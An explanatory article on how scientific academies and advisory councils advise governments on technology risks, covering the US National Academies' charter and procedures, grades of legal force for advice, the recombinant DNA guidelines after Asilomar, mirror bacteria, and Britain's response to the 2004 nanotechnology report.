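# Scientific academies and advisory councils that advise governments on technology risks

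## What scientific advisory bodies are and what the law can require of them

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts that gives a government findings or recommendations but does not itself make or enforce rules. Governments turn to such bodies when they must make decisions about a technology that few of their own officials understand, such as nuclear reactors and gene splicing in the last century and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in this one. Governments are usually free to disregard the advice. Some legislatures have required ministers or agencies to ask for advice or respond to it publicly, and in rare cases to follow it.

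An advisory body produces a document, and someone else decides what to do. It lacks the powers that a legislature gives a regulator to write rules, grant or refuse licences, inspect premises and impose fines. In November 2020, ten of the eleven voting members of a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration voted against treating the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. The agency approved the drug the following June. Three members resigned in protest, but the agency was legally free to do this because the vote was only advice.

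Advisory bodies come in four main types. A national academy is a society of leading scientists or engineers who elect its new members. It often has a state charter and also advises the government; the Royal Society in London and the US National Academy of Sciences are the best known. A standing advisory committee is a permanent body that advises one agency on recurring questions, as the reactor safeguards committee does at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Governments appoint temporary commissions after an accident or a public alarm, and these disband once they have reported. President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant finished within seven months. International assessment panels, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, gather scientists from many countries to judge what the published literature supports. They do no research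 of their own and answer to no single government.

### The National Academy of Sciences

The American academy is the usual model for the rest, though its legal position is unusual for such a prestigious body. In March 1863 Abraham Lincoln signed *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences*. The Act named the founding members, capped ordinary membership at fifty and let the members fill every vacancy themselves. In return, the Academy had to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a government department called on it. The government would pay the actual expenses, but the Academy could receive no other compensation.

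The cap on membership is gone, but the Academy's duty to report when the government asks is still in the U.S. Code, almost word for word, under *Patriotic and National Observances, Ceremonies, and Organizations*. The charter does not require the government to ask for reports, or to answer or act on those it receives.

The charter also provides no budget, and in practice the Academy has come to fulfill its duty to report on request through negotiated contracts. It does most of its advisory work through its operating arm, the National Research Council, which it set up in 1916. President Wilson asked the Academy to make the council permanent in a 1918 executive order. Later presidents amended the order, which now allows agencies to cover the Academy's costs through grants and contracts. Agencies can also hire the Academy without competitive bidding when they judge that no other source has the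 expertise and independence they need. The National Academy of Engineering and what is now the National Academy of Medicine developed under the same charter, and the three call themselves the National Academies.

The federal government is by far the National Academies' largest customer. In its 2024 tax filing, the National Academy of Sciences reported spending $191.8 million on US government contracts and grants and $100.1 million on other studies, projects and services. Zhang (2026), in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding*, reported that the second Trump administration cancelled more than 50 of the Research Council's contracts. The Council cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000 and merged five program divisions into two centers. Its spending fell by 8% in 2025, and its spending on direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14%. A spokesperson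 cautioned that spending in one year partly reflects awards from earlier years, so these percentages do not measure the effect of the cancellations. Some of the financial weakness also predates the cancellations. Wadman (2025), in *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing*, reported deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023.

A study begins with a statement of task, the formal set of questions the committee must answer. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, their staff and the sponsor agree on these questions and on the length and cost of the work. A committee of the Research Council's governing board must then approve the plan, and it occasionally rejects a study it considers badly framed. Staff collect names from many sources and draw up a slate, the Academy's president approves a provisional list, and the public may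 comment on it. Nominees, who serve unpaid, fill in disclosure forms and discuss their interests and leanings together at the first meeting.

The committee gathers most of its evidence in open meetings and keeps a public file of what outsiders submit. It deliberates and drafts in private. It aims for a consensus report whose findings all members accept, though any member may add a dissent. Outside experts then review the draft, and the committee sees their comments without their names. It must reply to the comments but need not agree with them, and one or two independent monitors judge whether the replies are adequate. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, not whether they would have reached the same ones, and a committee must acknowledge where a recommendation rests mainly on value judgments. The sponsor and the public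 get the report only after sign-off. According to the National Academy of Engineering's account of the process, sponsors have no opportunity to suggest changes.

These rules keep sponsors from controlling a study's findings but leave them a large say in the question it addresses. Under the earlier account of the process, sponsors would have no control over a study once its task and budget were final. The National Academies' current statement of principles allows a project's scope to change after work has begun, in response to outside conditions or a change in sponsors, if every sponsor agrees. The Academies also intend to avoid projects that would require value judgments or look like advocacy, which is hard to do when advising on technology risk because someone has to judge how much risk is too much.

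### The open-meetings law and the quarrel over conflicts of interest

Advisory groups covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 need a legal exemption to deliberate in private. The Act applies to groups that a federal agency sets up or "utilizes" to get advice. They must have a balanced membership, announce their meetings and normally hold them in public, with a federal official present who can adjourn them. The Academy had long assumed that its committees fell outside the Act. Then the Animal Legal Defense Fund, an animal protection group, sued over an Academy committee that was revising a guide to laboratory animal care used by federal health agencies. Benowitz reported in *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* that the case might force the Academy to open its committees' proceedings to the public. In January 1997 a federal appeals court in Washington sided with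 the plaintiffs, ruling that the Act applied because the health department had "utilized" the committee.

The Academy objected that the Act would subject its committees to government supervision as well as open their meetings to the public, and Congress amended the Act before the end of the year. The amendment removed the Academy's committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee and added Section 15, which set separate conditions for them. An agency may not use advice from a committee it managed or controlled. The Academy must publish the names of proposed members and invite comment, hold its evidence-gathering meetings in public, issue brief summaries of closed meetings, and release the final report with the names of its reviewers. The National Academies state that they run their advisory committees in line with Section 15. If the Academy breaches these conditions, the agency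 cannot use the report it paid for, which gives the Academy a strong commercial reason to comply.

Section 15 also requires the Academy to keep people with a relevant conflict of interest off a committee unless it finds the conflict unavoidable and discloses it promptly. Under the National Academies' policy, a conflict is unavoidable if the Academies could find nobody else with the required expertise who was available and had no conflict.

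Critics think the definition of a conflict of interest is too narrow. In December 2021 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the Academy's president about a $1.2 million study that Congress had requested on drugs sold in oversized vials. Patients and insurers pay for the surplus, which hospitals throw away. The committee advised Congress against making manufacturers repay that cost. At least seven of its fourteen members had present or past ties to drug companies that its report did not mention, and two more had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. One member was working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served. POGO also pointed to a 2011 report that favoured wider access to pain treatment. Nine of that panel's nineteen members had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers within three years of the work. POGO proposed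 eleven reforms, including ending the rule that ignored holdings under $15,000, disqualifying members for relationships in the past ten years, and disclosing the Academies' own income from interested companies.

The Academies distinguish a point of view from a conflict of interest. Members may hold strong opinions, which the Academies try to balance across a committee. The Academies exclude a person only for an interest, ordinarily financial and current, that the committee's work could directly affect. They defended this policy in 2017, after Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in the journal PLOS ONE that six of the twenty members of a committee on genetically engineered crops had undisclosed financial conflicts. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy and that it was unfair of outsiders to substitute their own definition. The reply is consistent, but it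 does not answer POGO's complaint, which is about the policy itself rather than breaches of it. Such ties do not prove that a committee reached the wrong answer, but they give a government that dislikes the answer a reason to set it aside.

In 2026 a dispute of this kind threatened the federal money on which the Academies depend. At the end of 2025 they and the Federal Judicial Center, the education arm of the federal courts, had published a new edition of a manual on scientific evidence for judges. Republican attorneys general complained that the people who wrote its climate chapter favoured the plaintiffs in lawsuits against oil companies, and the Center dropped the chapter in January. The Academies kept it online through two more rounds of complaints. *Trump Debarment Threat Calls For Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026) reports that on 19 July President Trump directed the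 officials who can bar organisations from federal awards to investigate the Academies. Less than three weeks later the Academies took the chapter down and announced a review of how they had produced it. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) quotes their assurance that the review did not concern the validity of climate science. *‘Trying to bury the science’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a spokesperson expected the review to finish in the fall.

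The complaint had some substance. Drawing on emails released by a House committee, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the chapter, reports in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (2026) that the Academies first invited a lawyer affiliated with a firm that represents cities and counties suing fossil-fuel companies. He says the lawyer kept helping with the draft after the Judicial Center had asked him not to be a co-author. The two named authors deny that they favour such litigation, and Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress want the chapter restored. Whatever the review finds, the timing is awkward for the Academies, because their principles rule out removing reports that have passed review and they had left this chapter up for six months until their funding came under threat.

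### Grades of legal force

A body has statutory authority when an act of a legislature creates it or gives it duties or powers. This authority is separate from the legal force of the body's advice, which comes in seven grades. An academy chartered by Congress, for example, can still produce advice that nobody has to follow.

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No legal standing | The government may ignore the advice | No government has to answer the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries |
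| Duty to consult | The government must obtain the body's advice before it decides | British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class |
| Duty to publish | The advice must go on the public record | US law makes the reactor safeguards committee's reports on licence applications public |
| Duty to respond | The government must answer publicly and give reasons where it departs from the advice | British ministers must publish reasons if they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one the Climate Change Committee recommends |
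| Power to obtain information | The body can demand documents or testimony | Congress gave the Three Mile Island commission the power to subpoena witnesses |
| Power to start a regulator's procedure | A formal act by the body sets a regulator's process going | The EU's scientific panel on AI can send a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model, to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on such models |
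| Binding advice | The decision-maker must follow the advice | In 1992 Congress required radiation standards for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site to be consistent with the Academy's findings |

A body may hold several of these grades at once, but holding a high one does not mean it also holds the lower ones. The Three Mile Island commission could compel testimony, but no law required President Carter to adopt its recommendations.

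A legal duty only to consult an advisory body is a weak requirement, because ministers can meet it by asking for advice and then rejecting it. In 2008 the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers had consulted as required, advised the British government to leave cannabis in Class C, the category with the lightest penalties. Ministers moved it up to Class B the following January.

A duty to respond constrains governments more, mainly because of judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was lawful and adequately reasoned. Even a judge who would not rule on a scientific dispute can find that an agency gave no proper reason for rejecting its advisers' advice, and send the decision back. Some laws also let advisers set off the duty to respond. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a committee of experts from federal agencies can designate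 a chemical for priority testing. The Environmental Protection Agency then has twelve months to either begin a rule that would require the tests or publish its reasons for not doing so, so the committee can prevent indefinite delay but cannot dictate the outcome.

### How advice works without compulsion

Most advice has no such backing, but some of it still changes policy. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven senses in which policymakers "use" research, which later writers tend to reduce to three. In direct use, the sense most people have in mind, an official obtains the knowledge needed for a decision and chooses accordingly. Weiss thought this was uncommon because it requires a well-defined decision, agreed goals and findings that arrive in time. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials and legislators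 see a problem, until even people who have never read the study take its framing for granted. Weiss thought this was more common, and warned that false or outdated findings can spread this way as easily as sound ones. In political use, an official who has already decided uses research to argue for that decision. Weiss did not consider this improper, provided that nobody distorts the findings and all sides have access to them.

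These distinctions complicate attempts to measure an advisory body's influence. Counting accepted recommendations credits the body with decisions that ministers had already made, and misses changes in thinking that appear ten years later. Legal duties also affect some kinds of use more than others. A duty to respond affects direct use because it applies to a particular decision. Conceptual use depends far more on whether people outside government can read the advice, so a duty to publish may do more to encourage it than a duty to consult in private.

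In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues asked why some scientific information moves people to act and some does not. They found three qualities that mattered to the information's users. Information is credible if its evidence and arguments seem technically sound, relevant ("salient" in the paper) if it bears on a choice the user faces, and legitimate if the process behind it seems fair to people with differing values and interests. Improving one quality can weaken another. The Academies' statement of task makes a report relevant by letting the sponsor help frame the question, but the sponsor's involvement may lead an outsider to doubt that the process was fair. A panel without any industry scientists may seem more impartial to the public but know less about the product, and the companies concerned will dismiss it.

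Credibility also depends on keeping to science, or appearing to. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise the US environmental and drug regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that advisers have no pre-existing line between science and policy to follow. For example, whether a chemical that causes tumours in mice endangers people at low doses is partly a question of fact and partly a question of how cautious to be. Advisers and officials negotiate which parts to call "scientific", and whoever wins the label gains authority over the answer. Jasanoff did not consider this corrupt. In her cases, the committees whose advice held up had often worked out a boundary that both the agency and its critics could accept. A statute that gives weight to a body's scientific findings therefore also gives power to whoever decides which findings count as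 scientific.

Pielke, the critic of the climate chapter, drew a related distinction in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate uses expertise to narrow the government's choice towards one option. An honest broker widens or at least clarifies the choice by setting out the options and their probable consequences, and leaves the decision to people whom voters can remove. Pielke regarded open advocacy as a respectable part of democratic politics, but he objected to advisers who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He called this stealth issue advocacy, and he brought much the same charge against the Academies in 2026. He thought a committee of mixed views was better suited to honest brokering than a lone scientist.

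The distinction is hard to apply because the committee has to choose which options to list, and if it leaves one out, it narrows the government's choice without saying so. The distinction also fits poorly with the legal grades. A government can accept or reject a single recommendation and give its reasons, which a court can check. If a committee offers four options and prefers none, a duty to give reasons for departing from its advice has almost no effect, because the government can choose any of the four without departing from it.

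## Recombinant DNA: advice enforced through research funding

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy a gene from another species. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised on its dangers two years later. No law required anyone to follow the advice. But by 1976 it had led to detailed rules for most American laboratories in the field, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made compliance a condition of its grants.

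### From a letter to a set of rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold. Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the Academy to look into such hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

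The committee's eleven members published their answer in *Science* in July 1974 as a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'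 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson (1991), who became director of NIH a few months after the meeting, reconstructed it from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg settled the invitation list of about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a scientist whose organism escaped, and one of them suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson thought the lawyers' session strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people voted against it the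 next day, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The barriers would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved. The paper also recommended that a few experiments remain on hold, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

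NIH had already created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent most of 1975 drafting permanent ones. The committee's role was advisory, and the decision was made by Fredrickson, the NIH director. He held a public hearing on the draft, sent the committee further questions and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

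### How the containment levels worked

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment, graded P1 to P4, kept organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, graded EK1 to EK3 for work with *E. coli*, relied on bacteria that would probably die if they escaped.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
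| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility where staff work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness researchers have confirmed in animals or people |

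In a "shotgun" experiment, a researcher cut up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the mixed fragments into *E. coli*. The NIH guidelines put shotgun experiments with monkey DNA in the strictest permitted class because, as Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, primate tissue may harbour viruses that infect people, and primate genes may be active in the human body. These experiments required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system, so researchers had to use P4 with EK2, and few P4 laboratories existed. The same experiment with bird DNA required P3 with EK2. If the researcher first isolated a harmless bird gene to 99% purity, either the P or the EK level could drop by one. The rules therefore gave scientists a practical reason to design safer experiments, because they could do them in cheaper laboratories.

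### Why scientists complied

NIH built the guidelines into its usual procedure for awarding grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of the proposed work, state the containment they would use and certify that the laboratory had the necessary facilities and training. The panels of scientists who judged the application's merit also reviewed these statements. Each university had to set up a biohazard committee to inspect its laboratories. The National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and other federal funders soon applied the same rules to their grantees. Johnson (1982) pointed out in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them against anyone who took its money. NIH could do so by withholding funds, without needing inspectors or prosecutors.

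The field was also small enough that its leading scientists knew one another, as Pollack's telephone call showed, and they were used to having panels of colleagues judge their work. NIH recommended that published papers describe the containment used, and Fredrickson planned to ask journal editors to request it, so a scientist who used inadequate containment would have to hide it from the people whose opinion mattered most. The moratorium also gave scientists a reason to help get rules written, because they needed an agreed set before they could resume their experiments.

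Congress meanwhile threatened to write stricter rules. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to all research, and the following year a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counted sixteen bills in 1977. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the work until a risk assessment was complete. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, cleared their committees, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress also took no action on a milder bill in 1980, which would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work.

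Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a statute because NIH could revise them quickly as evidence came in. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* adds that his staff drafted an early, modest bill, mainly to override local restrictions. It is hard to say how much the threat of legislation contributed to compliance. The threat was greatest in 1977 and 1978, but cooperation continued after it faded.

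### Local law and private companies

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. Harvard's plan for a special laboratory alarmed residents, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. *Current Opinion*, an account by the critical scientists' group Science for the People, gives the moratorium's length as three months, while Talbot gives six. The city appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. No member knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After 75 hours of testimony, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

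The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their premises. The ordinance prohibited any experiment that NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ruled out the monkey experiment described above. It also adopted future changes to the guidelines, but if NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the work before the lower level could be used. The council extended the rules to large-scale commercial research and manufacturing in 1981, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Several other cities, along with New York State and Maryland, also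 gave the guidelines legal force.

Elsewhere, companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines, but many chose not to. In 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance, which let companies register experiments and have NIH check their safety committees, and NIH protected their trade secrets. Fifty-one companies had registered committees by 1983. Companies also asked permission to exceed the ten-litre limit on certain cultures to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH granted it after its advisory committee reviewed each proposal. Approval probably had commercial value for a new industry that faced public suspicion and possible lawsuits. It is unclear from the registrations how many companies stayed away, and Britain's later voluntary scheme for nanotechnology had the same weakness.

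### Looser rules and a weaker committee

NIH began to relax the guidelines once it had better evidence. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the K-12 strain into a dangerous pathogen. A revision in December 1978 lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest. It also created a standing procedure for amendments. Anyone could propose one, NIH published it for comment, the committee debated it in public and the director decided. Amendments followed about every three months. By July 1981 NIH had exempted most work with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of all experiments.

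That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped run Asilomar, proposed with Allan Campbell that the guidelines become a voluntary code without penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17–3 for an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The committee later turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients. NIH proposed to abolish the committee in July 1996 and received 71 written comments, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). NIH kept the committee but gave up its own power to approve individual gene-therapy trials, leaving that decision to the Food and Drug Administration. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of trials, renamed the committee, and broadened its remit to cover emerging biotechnologies. Congress had no part in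 these changes. The committee's influence came from NIH, which had created it and could withdraw that influence with a notice in the Federal Register.

### Who decided what counted as a risk

Critics objected from the start to how scientists had defined the problem. Asilomar's working groups dealt with biohazards, the risk that an altered organism would cause disease or ecological damage. *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 history of the debate, describes other questions people were asking at the time, such as whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to genetic engineering of humans. The expertise was narrow even on biohazards. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, noticed that there were no ecologists.

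Science for the People sent the conference an open letter demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. The signatories were geneticists and molecular biologists, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to NIH's role because an agency that promoted the research would also be policing it.

Defenders of the process answer that the dangers proved smaller than feared. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms over ten years without a demonstrated hazard. This is good evidence that the containment was adequate, and probably stricter than necessary. It does not address the complaint about who should decide, or the ethical questions. Fredrickson himself thought that the later safety record should not count in judging Asilomar, since nobody there could have known it.

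The Cambridge review board is a better test of the critics' case because its members were outsiders with no stake in the research. They came to nearly the same conclusion as NIH, which counts against the suspicion that scientists had set lenient rules to suit themselves. The board's work also shows that ordinary citizens could master the subject, so there was little reason to exclude them. NIH's advisory committee had begun with scientists alone, but in 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Fredrickson had doubted that laypeople could follow the science, but he came to support the change because it eased the political conflict.

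### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists are now debating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and natural predators might be unable to digest it.

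In December 2024, 38 scientists set out these dangers in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work. As in 1974, some of those who gave the warning had hoped to do the work themselves. The group estimated that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to thirty years.

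The National Academies have played a smaller part than they did in 1974. At the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, they held a workshop on the science and its possible governance, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Proceedings record what participants said and, unlike a consensus report, contain no committee recommendations, so the workshop produced nothing comparable to the request from Berg's committee.

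*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses". RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict. Public funders have some leverage because they can refuse to pay for mirror-life research. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards mirror cells.

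Two features of the 1970s are missing from the mirror-life case, however. Scientists then were impatient to resume experiments they already knew how to do, which put pressure on NIH to settle the rules. Few laboratories today are waiting for permission to build a mirror bacterium. The 1976 guidelines also depended on learning from experience. NIH set strict limits, watched what happened and then loosened them. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach would offer little protection against mirror life, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

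Prevention would therefore have to reach every laboratory capable of the work. In the 1970s Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines, and Britain wrote similar ones. China and the European Union have shown interest in mirror-life research, and a condition on American grants would not bind scientists paid by another government or a private investor. For this reason Kalra and her colleagues give an understanding with China priority over domestic controls.

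## Nanotechnology in Britain: an academy report and a voluntary scheme

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials with at least one dimension between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size a material's properties can change. Gold in a ring is inert, but gold nanoparticles speed up chemical reactions, partly because small particles expose far more surface for the same weight. Gold particles of about two nanometres may also bind to DNA. Safety tests on the ordinary form of a material may therefore reveal little about the safety of its nanoparticles. By 2003 companies were already selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles, and some campaigners wanted a moratorium.

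### The academies' inquiry

In June 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, commissioned a study of nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group. Its members were more varied than the scientists who ran Asilomar, and included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and the head of the National Consumer Council. The group took written evidence and held hearings and workshops with scientists, companies and campaigners. It also hired a market research firm to survey about 1,000 people and run two public workshops. Only 29% of those surveyed had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could give any definition of it.

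The academies published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies: Opportunities and Uncertainties* in July 2004, with 21 recommendations. They concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risks. They were concerned about manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that are free to move, rather than fixed inside a solid such as a tennis racket. They did not ask for a moratorium, but proposed that regulators treat these particles as new substances, that companies and researchers avoid releasing them until more was known, and that the government pay for dedicated research into their hazards.

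### What became of the recommendations

The government replied in February 2005. It accepted much of the advice and promised "an immediate programme of research", but declined to fund the research centre the academies wanted. A minister told Parliament that the government would instead create a group to coordinate research across government. The minister added that the Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior science advisory body, would review progress in 2007 and 2010 (Hansard, 2005).

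| What the academies recommended | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a dedicated centre for research on hazards | Declined, and set up a coordinating group without a budget | Toxicology and environmental research received about £3 million in five years; a national nanotoxicology centre was due to start work in late 2009 |
| Treat nanoparticles as new substances in chemicals law | Left the matter to EU negotiations | EU law required specific data on nanoforms from 2020, but within the registration of the ordinary substance |
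| Keep nanoparticles out of waste | Agreed, and persuaded companies to cooperate | Companies reduced or stored their waste |
| Prohibit the use of free nanoparticles to clean polluted land until research justified it | Asked companies to hold back | The Environment Agency knew of no such releases by 2007 |
| Have a scientific committee assess nanoparticles before their use in consumer products, and list them on labels | Agreed on assessment, but needed EU legislation | EU cosmetics law required notification and labelling from 2013 |
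| Make companies' safety-testing methods public | Chose voluntary disclosure | A reporting scheme received 13 submissions |
| Review protection for workers | Gave the task to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator | The regulator funded research and issued guidance, including specific advice on carbon nanotubes in 2009 |
| Hold a public dialogue | Funded several projects | The 2007 review found them poorly connected to policymakers |

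The refusal to fund a centre drew the quickest criticism. In *Britain balks at funding safety research* (Peplow, 2005), the physicist Richard Jones said, "The government had the chance to nail this, and they haven't taken it." In *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he doubted that the new coordinating group could make the research councils set money aside.

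Jones was right. The Council for Science and Technology's review, *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), found that the group had identified 19 research priorities but could not award any funds. It relied mainly on the research councils, which chose among scientists' proposals. Basic toxicity tests are rarely novel enough to win funding this way, even when a regulator needs the results. Over five years the government had spent about £10 million on ways to measure nanomaterials and only about £3 million on studying their toxicity and their effects on health and the environment. The academies had wanted at least £5–6 million a year for research on toxicity, health and the environment, roughly ten times the actual rate. Meanwhile the Department of Trade and Industry was investing £90 million over six years to help bring nanotechnology to market.

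The academies had already told the review, in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), that Britain had lost its early lead in the responsible development of the field because progress had been slow. The Council agreed, though its verdict was not fully independent of theirs, because Mark Welland, one of its three outside experts, had served on the academies' working group. But the spending figures came from the government, and nearly all the witnesses thought the research effort inadequate.

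More funding followed, and the UK Government (2009) listed £3 million in Medical Research Council grants since 2007, £1.25 million from the Department of Health and a joint programme with the United States worth more than £6 million. It also announced that the Health Protection Agency had established a National Nanotoxicology Research Centre, five years after the academies had asked for something similar. The review probably helped, since it assessed ministers against their own promise of "substantial progress" within two years, but new evidence of harm was also emerging. In 2004 the academies had singled out carbon nanotubes because they are shaped like asbestos fibres. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and found that certain forms could produce reactions similar to those caused by some types of asbestos. The workplace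 regulator issued its guidance on nanotubes the following spring.

### The Voluntary Reporting Scheme

The government also needed to know which nanomaterials British companies were handling and what those companies knew about the risks, so the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) proposed a scheme to ask them. It wanted the information partly to decide whether existing controls were adequate. Defra sent its plan to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies in twelve weeks. In its reply, the Royal Society joined the engineers in broadly supporting the scheme, provided that it did not delay research on health and the environment.

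The scheme opened in September 2006 and was to run for two years, as The Engineer's *Defra launches nano initiative* reported. Defra asked manufacturers, users, importers and researchers for data on the properties of their free engineered nanomaterials, to help it judge hazard and exposure. They faced no penalty for ignoring the request and had no rigid form to fill in. In the Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, Gabriel Aeppli of University College London welcomed both features because they spared companies paperwork that might deter innovation.

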